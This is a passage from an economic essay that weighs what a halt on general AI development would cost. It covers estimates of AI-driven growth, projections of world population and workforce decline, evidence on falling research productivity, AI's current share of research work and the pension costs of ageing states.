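| 20% | 1.25 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 99% | 100 | 26% |

Goldin dismisses a prediction he attributes to Amodei, that American growth will rise to 10–15% a year. In the table, growth that fast requires AI to take over around 90% of all work, including most care and construction, within two decades. Amodei was less definite than Goldin suggests. According to e15, he mentioned 5%, 10% and 15% and said there was no scientific way to calculate such numbers.

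### If machines did all the work

When *a* reaches 100%, the formula gives infinite output, so something else must set the limit. In models of full automation, such as those from the research group Epoch AI, the limit is how fast the economy can build more machines.

In today's economy, doubling the number of machines does not double output, because there are no more workers to operate them. If machines could do everything, including building other machines, doubling them would double output. The economy would then grow at the rate

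*g* = *s* × (*Y*/*K*) − *d*,

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *Y*/*K* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose machines do all the work and people reinvest a quarter of output. If each dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, roughly as in rich countries now, and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows about 3.3% a year. If computers and robots were so cheap that a dollar of capital produced a dollar a year, it would grow 15% a year, even with 10% wearing out. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap compared with what they produce, and growth accelerates if they keep getting cheaper.

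### What a halt would lose

The table shows how much lower income would be after a 40-year halt if growth without AI were 1% a year and the halt eliminated the whole gain from AI. The percentages are upper limits because people would keep some of the gain from existing systems.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Points added per year | Loss if the effect lasts ten years | Loss if it lasts 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
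| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| European Central Bank staff, faster adoption | 0.3 | 2.9% | 11% |
| World Bank, middle of the estimates | 0.6 | 5.8% | 21% |
| World Bank, optimistic | 1.0 | 9.4% | 33% |
| World Bank, "transformative" | 1.9 | 17% | 53% |
| Total growth of 10%, as Amodei suggested | 9 | 57% | 97% |

Most of the US studies in the World Bank survey assume a one-time boost over about a decade, so the ten-year column suits them better. In the bank's "transformative" scenario, global productivity grows by 2.7% a year, matching the best decade any economy has had. The bank calls its scenarios illustrative upper bounds, partly because they assume poor countries gain as much as rich ones. Lower investment under a halt could eventually increase the losses in the first five rows by up to about half.

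### What the data show so far

AI clearly helps with some jobs. It raised the productivity of customer-support workers in the Philippines by 15% on average, and some studies of office tasks find gains of 50% or more. In other cases, expert users gained little or worked more slowly.

The effects on whole firms are smaller. A Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, described in e15, found that labour productivity was about 4% higher at firms that adopted AI. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that 69% of firms used AI, but the average manager used it for only about an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten firms saw no measurable effect on productivity or employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under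 half a point a year.

American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since 2020, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The extra 0.7 points is a large gain, but AI cannot have caused all of it, because the acceleration began more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The IMF finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, though AI explains only a small part of the improvement. In April 2026 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said the effect of AI adoption was not yet visible in macroeconomic data (Lokmat Times, *AI boom yet to lift global productivity*, 2026).

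These figures fit the lower estimates but do not rule out the higher ones. The gains may arrive late, as they did with electric motors. Most of the studies also measured people using AI as an assistant, so they provide little evidence about systems that could do a whole job.

### Whether AI could make people poorer

Goldin thinks AI could even slow growth. Data centres could push up energy prices and interest rates. If medicine lengthens life faster than it cures dementia, more workers will have to care for the old. Incomes could also fall if AI replaced junior staff without doing their work much more cheaply, because people would lose the jobs where they gain experience.

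Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, in *Robots Are Us*, model a more severe version, in which smart machines can leave everyone worse off in the long run. In their model, older people own most of the machines and gain from them, while young people live on wages, which fall as machines replace workers. The young then save less, so later generations have less capital and buy less of what the machines produce. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff objects that an influential rival theory of automation treats society as a single person. Such a person would gain as an owner whatever they lost as a worker, so that theory could not show one generation becoming poorer for the benefit of another.

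If this model is right, a halt might raise the incomes of future generations. But Benzell and colleagues find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the loss, whereas blunt measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting the labour supply, can make it worse. A halt would also be blunt, so their argument is a better case for redistributing the gains from AI than for a halt.

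### The shock of stopping

A sudden halt would hit share prices as well as the investment that Bloomberg Economics credits with half of recent American growth. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has gained nearly $33 trillion in value since ChatGPT appeared, according to the Bloomberg article that NDTV published. Almost three-quarters of that gain came from 20 companies, most tied to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index could fall as much as 50% if AI spending does not pay off.

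In October 2026 the IMF modelled a sharp fall in AI investment after disappointing productivity or profits. In that scenario, global output would be 1.1% lower and American output 1.8% lower by 2028, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). An IMF official said that even this scenario was unlikely to cause a global recession. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, puts the loss at up to 1.3 percentage points of global growth in 2028 and adds that the IMF did not say how likely the scenario was.

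Investment could fall further under a halt than in the IMF's scenario. The same Chinese article cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres and related infrastructure will average about 3.6% of GDP a year until 2032. Some of this spending would continue, because companies would still need data centres to run existing models. The United States also imports much of the equipment, which limits how much the spending adds to its own output (The Straits Times, *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, 2026). If all the spending stopped and half of it had gone on imports, the direct loss would be about 1.8% of American GDP, before any effect from falling share prices. Countries that supply the hardware would suffer too, including South Korea, whose exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

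If Acemoglu's figure is right, this shock would matter more than the lost productivity for a long time. At 0.07 points a year, AI would need about 26 years to add 1.8% to output. But if AI really adds that little, investors will probably be disappointed and the crash would happen even without a halt. It would then be wrong to count the whole crash as a cost of the halt. If AI would have met investors' expectations, the halt would cause the crash, but the long-run loss would also be much larger.

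### What would settle the question

Giving up general AI would reduce growth only slightly on the low estimates, but on the highest ones the loss would be far larger than any other economic figure in the debate, including the cost of an ageing population.

Goldin writes that Elon Musk expects AI to double American growth to more than 4% next year, while the IMF forecasts 2.3% for 2027. One year of high growth would not prove Musk right, because building data centres raises growth whether or not anyone uses them productively. A rise in output per hour after the building boom levels off would be better evidence, especially if it were fastest in the industries that use the most AI.

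Over a longer period, care and construction matter most. If robots come to do much of that work for less than human workers are paid, the weak-links argument fails and growth well above 4% becomes plausible. If workers instead move into those jobs while law and software keep getting cheaper, Goldin is probably right.

How much growth a halt would give up depends most directly on how much firms gain from each new generation of models. Researchers could measure this by comparing firms that upgrade with similar firms that keep using older models. If upgrading adds little after the first few years, a halt would give up little growth, because firms could eventually get most of it from the AI they already have.

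## How fast populations and workforces will shrink

If general AI could have made up for a shrinking workforce, the harm from a halt depends partly on how much the workforce shrinks before the halt ends.

World population is still growing. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that it will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2024 edition is the newest, and the Division was still citing it on its website in November 2026. The next revision was due in July 2026, but the UN has postponed it to 2027, partly because of aid cuts, according to *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), a commentary by the campaign group The Overpopulation Project.

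The UN puts the chance that world population will peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% ten years earlier. In a UN scenario with lower birth rates, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and drops to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). The central forecast could also be too low. *New population tool*, from Population Connection, an advocacy group that wants more family planning, shows that a world fertility rate of 2.2 births per woman in 2050, instead of 2.1, would put the population on course to pass 11 billion by 2100.

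### Where the 2050s peak comes from

Newspapers often report that world population will peak around 2055. A column in The Korea Herald gives that year without a source, while Penn Today's *‘Marry or be fired’ and other global efforts to boost fertility* attributes it to Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania. His latest forecast, published with Patrick Norrick in *Terra Incognita* (2026), is a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to CHIP's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026). He told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that his path and the UN's low scenario are "on top of each other". Most headlines about a peak in the 2050s therefore go back to his forecast or to a scenario that the UN itself does not consider the most likely.

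Other forecasts fall between these paths or close to the UN's. *Peak human* calculates the outcome if current fertility trends continued for ten more years and the UN's assumptions applied only after that. Samir KC of IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, extends scenarios that the Wittgenstein Centre helped to develop. In his central scenario, described in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), population falls by 2.4% between about 2080 and 2100, then by a further 58% to 4.2 billion by 2300, which implies about 10 billion people in 2100.

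| Projection | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| UN, central | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| IIASA, central | about 10.2 billion, around 2080 | about 10 billion |
| *Peak human*, ten more years of current trends | 9.6 billion, 2065 | 8.9 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion, around 2056 | close to the UN's low scenario |
| UN, low fertility | 8.9 billion, 2053 | 7.0 billion |

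Pielke notes that the central IIASA and UN forecasts for world population in 2100 now nearly agree, because IIASA's estimates have risen since 2013 while the UN's have fallen. The IIASA forecast is therefore no longer a reason to doubt the UN's.

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table comes mainly from different assumptions about fertility. The UN's central path assumes that birth rates in many low-fertility countries will stop falling or recover, and that the steep declines elsewhere will slow. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and territories and found country-specific downward trends in 219, none of which was levelling off. The disagreement with the UN is larger than Fernández-Villaverde suggested when he told Thompson that they were "already fighting about the second decimal". The UN's low scenario assumes about half a child fewer per woman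 than its central one for most of the century.

Recent birth figures support the lower population projections. The UN expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000. China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, compared with 6.2 in the UN's central projection and 4.7 in its low one. That put China 40% of the way from the central projection to the low one within two years. Fernández-Villaverde thinks the UN finds it hard to change its message after decades of warning about overpopulation. He may be right, but the UN has repeatedly lowered its forecasts, and its past overestimates don't show that fertility will keep falling for another 20 or 30 years, as he expects. Birth records are also least reliable in sub-Saharan Africa, where most future population growth will take place.

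### Momentum, and why workers go first

Fernández-Villaverde believes that world fertility fell below replacement in 2023. *Replacement* is the rate at which each generation is as large as the one before, about 2.1 births per woman. It is above two because more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls below this level, because the large generations born earlier are still having children and few of them have died. Demographers call this *momentum*. A couple with one child are not replacing themselves, but as long as the four grandparents are alive, the family has grown. The UN expects momentum to account for 79% of world population growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. The number of women of childbearing age should keep rising until the late 2050s.

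Population momentum can also cause decline. In the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, the UN expects the number of women aged roughly 15 to 49 to fall by a third between 2024 and 2054. Fertility there would have to rise by half, for example from 1.2 to 1.8 births per woman, to keep the number of births constant.

The workforce can begin to shrink while the population is still growing. Leaving aside migration and early deaths, the workforce changes each year by the number of people who turn 20 minus the number who turn 65, while the population changes by births minus deaths. Suppose everyone lives to 80, and a country had 600,000 births 80 years ago, a million during a baby boom 65 years ago, 800,000 twenty years ago and 700,000 this year. Its population grows by 100,000 this year, but its workforce shrinks by 200,000, because the baby boomers are retiring and will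 live for another 15 years.

In countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN expects the total population to fall by 14% between 2024 and 2054. The workforce will probably shrink faster than that, but more slowly than the number of women under 50, because many workers are in their fifties and early sixties and belong to larger generations. If the workforce shrinks by a quarter, there will be about 13% fewer workers per inhabitant after 30 years. Output per worker would then have to grow by just under 0.5% a year to keep income per person constant. Most forecasts of productivity growth without general AI are higher than that, so ageing on this scale would slow income growth but would not by itself make incomes fall.

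In about 100 other countries, however, the UN expects the working-age share of the population to keep rising until 2054. The table shows how the outlook varies among eight large economies. The figures for 2100 come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute whose forecast starts from 2017.

| Country | Outlook |
|---|---|
| China | 1.4 billion in 2017, 732 million in 2100 |
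| South Korea | 53 million in 2017, 27 million in 2100 |
| Japan | 128 million in 2017, 60 million in 2100 |
| Italy | 61 million in 2017, 31 million in 2100 |
| Germany | past its peak, with 83.5 million people at the end of 2025 |
| United States | still growing in 2054 on the UN's central path |
| India | still growing in 2054, with a peak likely by the 2060s |
| Nigeria | still growing in 2054 on the UN's central path |

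The choice of forecaster matters less than one might expect for the countries in the first four rows. On the UN's figures, China could also lose more than half its people by 2100 (dpa-AFX, *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*), and Italy more than 40% (Our World in Data, *Which countries have already passed peak population*). Uncertainty about the global peak comes mainly from the countries that are still growing.

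### Ageing comes to an end, shrinking does not

At a fertility rate of 1.5, each generation is about 71% (1.5/2.1) as large as the one before. Births fall to 51% of their original level after two generations and to 26% after four. If women have their children at 30 on average, four generations take about 120 years, and births fall by about 1.1% a year.

The next table shows a country whose births were constant for a long time and have been falling at that rate for the past 30 years. Everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80, and nobody moves in or out. The last column is the *old-age dependency ratio*, the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age.

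| | Population | Workforce | Old-age dependency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 34 |
| After 30 years | 84 | 84 | 40 |
| After 50 years | 70 | 67 | 46 |
| After 100 years | 40 | 38 | 46 |
| After 150 years | 23 | 22 | 46 |

The country ages for about 50 years and then stops ageing, because from then on its old and young populations shrink at the same rate. A society that could cope with the ratio of old to young in year 50 should not face a worse one in year 150. By year 150, however, the population has fallen by more than three-quarters.

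The ratio's eventual level depends heavily on fertility and lifespan. With one child per woman, it would settle at 67 instead of 46. If people lived to 85 and still retired at 65, the 67 would rise to 95 and the 46 to 63. The UN counts China, Italy and South Korea among the countries with fewer than 1.4 births per woman. At 1.4 births and without migration, the ratio would eventually reach 49 if people lived to 80, or 68 if they lived to 85. The United States has a higher fertility rate, about 1.57, and immigration adds to its workforce.

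Even specialists can underestimate how fast a population decline compounds. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that Thailand's population would fall from 63 million to 2 million if the country kept its present fertility rate of 0.8 for 200 years without immigration. But at that rate each generation is only 38% as large as the last, so fewer than a million people would be left after 200 years.

### Whether depopulation would correct itself

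In *After the Spike*, the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso expect the world's population to peak at about 10 billion and then decline exponentially, just as it grew, according to the University of Navarra's review, *La despoblación mundial que viene*. The book's title refers to the shape of a graph in which human numbers rise steeply for a few centuries and then fall almost as quickly. Spears and Geruso want people to choose to have more children, without coercion, so that the population can stabilise not too far from today's level.

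In the research behind the book, Spears, Vyas and colleagues extend population projections by several centuries. They found that without a return towards replacement fertility, the period with more than 2 billion people alive would last only 400 years, and four-fifths of all births, past and future, would already have happened. If fertility does return to replacement, the size at which the population stabilises depends on when the rise begins. At a fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman, each generation of delay makes the stable population about 29% smaller.

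Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". Couples decide for themselves how many children to have, and have no reason to aim for a number that keeps the country's population constant, even if a shrinking population makes houses cheap and workers scarce. Small changes in those decisions also make a large difference to the average. If 15 of 100 women have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and five have four, the average is 1.8. If the number without children rises to 26, the number with one child rises to 23, and nobody has four, the average can drop to 1.3, though about three-quarters of the women have as many children as before.

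The UN's estimates support part of this. For the 24 countries with the lowest fertility whose populations have already peaked, the UN puts the probability of a return to 2.1 births per woman within 30 years at 0.1%.

Some of the decline in measured fertility is probably temporary. When women postpone having children, fewer births occur in those years, even if each woman eventually has as many children as her mother did. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick therefore expect a small rebound, but only to about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe. Earlier studies had raised hopes of a larger recovery as countries became more developed. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois examine that belief in an article summarised by IIASA, and argue that the common view of low fertility as a crisis is based on outdated assumptions. They object to the alarm about ageing,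 labour shortages and public finances, so their argument does not depend on birth rates recovering.

Another reply is that groups who have many children, often for religious reasons, will make up a growing share of humanity until the population starts to rise again. Suppose such a group accounts for 2% of births and doubles every generation, while everyone else has 1.5 children per woman. Total births fall to about half their original number after three generations, or 90 years, and pass the original number after six. This assumes that all the group's children stay and have equally large families. If a third of them leave in each generation and live like everyone else, births keep falling for about 150 years, to 35% of the original number. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept that a change in the population's make-up could overturn their forecast, but they think even very religious societies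 will probably sustain only about 1.8 births per woman. The growth of high-fertility groups is a serious reason to doubt that humanity would die out, but it is far too slow to supply workers during a 50-year halt.

Demographers consulted for a commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) also questioned Spears's warnings. They thought a dramatic fall in population within the next 100 years was unlikely, and considered the economic fears more speculation than science.

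### What a halt of each length would meet

If a 30-year halt began in 2027, the world would have nearly 10 billion people when it ended in 2057 on the UN's central path, and even on the low path the population would only just have passed its peak. After a 50-year halt, in 2077, the low path still has about as many people as are alive today, but they would be much older. Even on the central path, the world will have 2.2 billion people over 65 by the late 2070s, more than the number of children under 18. A halt of 20 to 50 years therefore has to be judged mainly by whether societies can look after and pay for their old people with fewer workers.

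East Asia and parts of Europe are exceptions. They would lose a large share of their people within 50 years, though other regions would still have plenty of young adults. The fear that there will be too few people to sustain invention, or to maintain what earlier generations built, applies much more to a halt of a century or longer. Nobody can confidently forecast populations that far ahead. In the four scenarios that KC extends, the largest population in 2100 is 1.6 times the smallest. By 2300, they range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

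Supporters of a 30-year halt can therefore largely ignore *After the Spike*. But supporters of a halt that would end only when experts agree that AI is safe need to consider it, unless they are confident that the experts will agree within a few decades.

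## Whether research slows without general AI

During a halt, people would have to develop new technology themselves, with the tools they already had. In an ageing world, there may be fewer people to do it. Having fewer researchers would slow growth more if each advance took more of them than the last.

### How many researchers an advance takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured *research productivity*, the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They mostly estimated that number by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage. If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

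Computer chips are their best-known case. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a processor kept growing by about 35% a year, but the research effort behind this grew more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. Crop yields also kept rising only because agricultural research expanded greatly. An OECD book discusses broader measures of American farm technology, which also show a slowdown that neither climate nor pests easily explain. For medicine, Bloom and his co-authors compared years of life saved with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. By that measure, productivity fell for heart disease and several cancers, in some cases only slightly and in one by a factor of 25.

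In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves about every 13 years, a fall of roughly 5% a year. To keep growth constant, research effort has to rise as fast as productivity falls. At 5% a year, it would have to grow about twelvefold over a 50-year halt (e^(0.05 × 50) ≈ 12.2), while the workforce shrank in many of the countries that do most of the research.

One possible reason for the decline is what the economist Benjamin Jones (not Bloom's co-author Charles Jones) calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, people must study longer before they can add to it, and they have to specialise and work in teams more. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes his conclusion that if this burden is an inevitable result of progress, the prospects for long-run growth are poor.

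Research can still be an excellent investment even as it gets harder. In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Governments could therefore justify spending much more on research during a halt, if they could find the people to do it.

### Why growth depends on the number of researchers

Economists summarise these findings in an equation for the growth of ideas:

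growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S* × *A*^(−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth forever. If β is positive, steady growth requires *S* to grow β times as fast as *A*, so the long-run growth rate of technology is limited to the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by β.

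Charles Jones puts β at about 3, based on the case studies in the paper with Bloom and assuming that twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. Technology then grows by 1% a year only if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. A country can sustain this for a long time by training a larger share of its people as researchers, but that share cannot rise forever. Jones estimates that temporary changes of this kind produced about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual US growth since the 1950s, a result Aschenbrenner highlights in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. Population growth is still the fundamental driver of long-run growth in recent work such as *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), although that model also includes a case where technical progress makes up for a shrinking population.

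The table applies the equation to a halt on advanced AI, with β set to 3. Technology starts at 100 and at first grows by 1% a year, close to the World Bank's recent figures for productivity growth.

| Change in number of researchers per year | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 50 years | Technology after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 1% | 1% | 165 |
| +1% | 0.73% | 0.56% | 143 |
| 0 | 0.63% | 0.40% | 136 |
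| −1% | 0.53% | 0.28% | 130 |

In the last three rows research slows a great deal, and by year 50 growth is close to what this discussion has called stagnation. But technology keeps improving, even with fewer researchers each year. Most of the loss occurs because the number of researchers stops growing. If that number then falls by 1% a year instead of staying constant, the difference is less than 5% by the end of a 50-year halt.

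### Jones on a shrinking population

The difference is much larger over centuries. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) models a population that shrinks forever. For simplicity, he assumes that everyone produces both goods and ideas. Each generation then adds fewer ideas than the last, so the total stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. Living standards stop rising while the population falls towards zero, an outcome he calls an "Empty Planet".

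If the population initially falls by 1% a year and technology initially grows by 1% a year, living standards level off at 60–90% above today's. In older models, where β is zero, they level off at 170% above today's. Jones writes that technology would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling, or around 250 years in the older models. These times are consistent with a population that falls by 0.5% a year. With the 1% population decline he uses to calculate living standards, his formulas give about 50 to 75 years, or just under 100 in the older models.

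In this model, if the population stays constant, however small, living standards keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly. The threat to growth is therefore continued population decline, and living standards would still rise if the world's population fell to 4 billion and stayed there.

Jones also finds that a society can wait too long to act. In his main example, a government that pays people to have more children can restore lasting growth if it starts early. Once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1% a year, another child adds so little to the flow of ideas that even the best policy leads to an Empty Planet. Technology in the last row of the table would take over a century to slow that much, so this risk is mainly a reason to worry about a halt with no end date.

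Knowledge never disappears in this model. If it decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall. Jones mentions Tasmania, where people lost technology over thousands of years, but the economist who drew attention to the case thought it mattered little for the world as a whole. Jones says his results are "not a forecast", and names AI as one thing that could keep living standards rising while the population falls.

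### Hanson's deadline

The economist Robin Hanson makes a stronger claim in *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate* (2023), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. Inventors try the easiest ideas first, but a richer world has better tools for finding more, and in the past these effects have about cancelled out. If the economy shrinks to half its peak, innovation should fall to half its peak rate or less. He concludes that in a shrinking economy innovation "grinds to a halt". A smaller market also makes it harder to spread fixed costs, so people might give up complex systems they could no longer afford to maintain.

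A reader objected that half as much innovation is still innovation. Hanson answered that in a steadily shrinking economy, each period adds a smaller fraction to everything people have ever done, and that fraction tends to zero. The reader is right in the short run and Hanson in the long run. If the economy halves every 60 years, innovation takes about 200 years to drop to a tenth of its peak rate.

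In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation is left. Suppose the economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks, then halves every *H* years. Its total output after the peak is finite, and an economy that had kept growing would produce the same amount in

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years.

With *D* at 24, *H* at 60 and a peak in 30 years, the world has about 73 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. His other examples give 58 and 92 years. He sees cheap human-level AI as a possible solution, because machines could replace the missing people. But he thinks it will be hard to build in time, and that policies to slow AI make it harder.

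On his central numbers, the economy would still be at 79% of its peak size at the end of a 50-year halt. The world would have used about 44 of its 73 years' worth of innovation, leaving 29 years' worth to build advanced AI. That might be plenty if researchers are already close, as many supporters of a halt believe. A 150-year halt would leave only about seven years' worth. If the population instead peaks in the mid-2080s, as the UN expects, the total rises from 73 to a little over 100 years' worth, and the economy could keep growing throughout a 50-year halt.

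Hanson's rule is also rough because it ignores the possibility that a shrinking society would devote a larger share of its people and money to research. He doubts that this would help much, because firms and governments have long tried to promote local innovation with little success. One reader replied that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth of today's population. Another argued that what matters is progress per year of human life, which stays the same if innovation and population fall in the same proportion. This argument addresses the concern that slow progress is bad in itself, but not the fear of decades of exposure to engineered pathogens.

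### Disputes over the evidence

The finding that ideas are getting harder to find depends on what counts as one idea. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show that research productivity in the chip industry fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and his co-authors use percentages for chips and crops but years of life for medicine. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to match past progress ensures that productivity falls wherever the number of researchers grows.

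This is a fair criticism of the paper's title. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been more accurate. But the cost of a halt depends on exponential growth. If a country's workforce shrinks by a certain percentage each year, output per worker has to rise by a similar percentage to keep total output from falling, however many transistors its engineers add.

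Guzey and colleagues make a stronger argument when they doubt that case studies can represent the whole economy. Any single technology eventually runs into limits, as vacuum tubes did, but new technologies may appear fast enough to compensate. Bloom and his co-authors answer with figures for the whole economy, but these rely on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. It is the part of output growth left over after accounting for labor and capital, so it can fall for reasons unrelated to research.

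Recent evidence from US firms suggests that this has happened. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and firms whose patents grew faster still gained about as much labour productivity as before. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain. An essay in Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms can learn to take out more patents on smaller inventions.

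If Fort and colleagues are right, human researchers could keep contributing to growth without a twelvefold increase in effort, which makes a halt look less harmful. But each AI researcher the halt prevented would also have contributed more.

Researchers also dispute whether discoveries have become less original. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, examined about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on, and found that disruptiveness had declined steeply since 1945. Holst and colleagues (2024) attributed that decline to database entries that listed no references, which automatically receive the highest score and were more common in the early decades. Until researchers settle this, the measure adds little to the case that research is slowing.

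*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but points out that people also get better at finding them. Growth has sped up over the long run, so the improvement must usually have outpaced the added difficulty. But in models like Jones's, much of that improvement came from population growth, which may not continue over the next century.

### Researchers the world has not used

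The number of researchers can grow for some time even if the population does not. Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. Africa has the same unused potential, and its young population is still growing.

Such reserves could last for much of a halt. With β at 3, doubling the number of researchers would keep technology growing by 1% a year for 23 years, and quadrupling it would do so for 46. If research effort has to grow by 5% a year, as Bloom's figures for the American economy imply, the same increases would last 14 and 28 years. The fourfold increase is an illustration, and the world could reach it only if many more children in poor countries got a good education and then a job in research. How much research funding reform and migration could help is a separate question.

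These researchers would also be available without a halt, so counting them lowers the estimated risk of stagnation more than it narrows the estimated gap between a world with a halt and one with general AI.

### AI as research labour

By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing part of the work of researchers, mainly at the companies that build it. Most of the figures come from those companies. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half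 of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

Outside checks are rarer and less favorable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. After Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. Mathematics is easier to check because software can verify a formal proof. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs.

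AI's contribution to research so far looks modest, even by the companies' figures. If AI did 26% of all research without any human effort and people moved to the rest, research effort would rise by at most 35%. A 5% yearly fall in research productivity would cancel that gain in six years. The true gain is probably smaller, since people still have to supervise the projects AI leads, and an AI company's own research is unusually easy to automate.

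A halt would prevent the growth beyond that point. Unless it also restricted computing power, laboratories could still run more copies of existing systems as chips became cheaper. Single-purpose scientific models would still help too. But people would have to choose the questions and check the answers, so the number of people doing this work would soon limit how much the extra copies achieved.

If general AI raised research effort tenfold at the start of the 50-year period and kept it there, technology would reach 252 by the end with β at 3, compared with 136 with a constant number of human researchers. A halt would therefore leave technology 46% lower in its final year than with general AI. Jones's alternative parameters, which allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, give almost the same loss. The boost to growth from a single increase in effort would fade, however, and by year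 50 growth would have dropped back to about 0.6% a year even with ten times the effort.

General AI could do more than that if the number of AI systems doing research kept growing. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that in models where economic growth comes from new ideas, the limits of human reproduction also limit growth. Companies can copy an AI researcher as fast as they can build the computers to run it, so under the same equation growth could continue for as long as computing power kept expanding, even if the human population shrank.

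## Whether ageing states can pay their way

An ageing state has to spend more on pensions, health care and long-term care, and more on interest if it borrows to cover them. Some people hope AI will bring enough growth to meet these costs, and a halt would end that hope. But growth helps governments less than it helps most households, because much of what a state pays for gets more expensive as incomes rise.

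The cost of pensions depends on two ratios:

pension spending ÷ GDP = (pensioners ÷ workers) × (average pension ÷ output per worker).

In the shrinking country from the section on population, where women have 1.5 children on average, the old-age dependency ratio rises from 34 to 46 over 50 years. If the average pension is 30% of output per worker, pensions cost 10.2% of GDP at the start and 13.8% at the end. Faster productivity growth doesn't reduce this share if pensions rise with wages, because the average pension then grows as fast as output per worker.

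Growth does help if pensions fall behind wages. Once a person has retired, an American pension rises only with prices. After 15 years, it has fallen 14% relative to wages if wages grow by 1% a year after inflation, and 26% if they grow by 2%. The state saves money because pensioners become poorer compared with workers. Without growth, it could make the same saving only by letting pensions lag behind prices, which would reduce what pensioners can buy.

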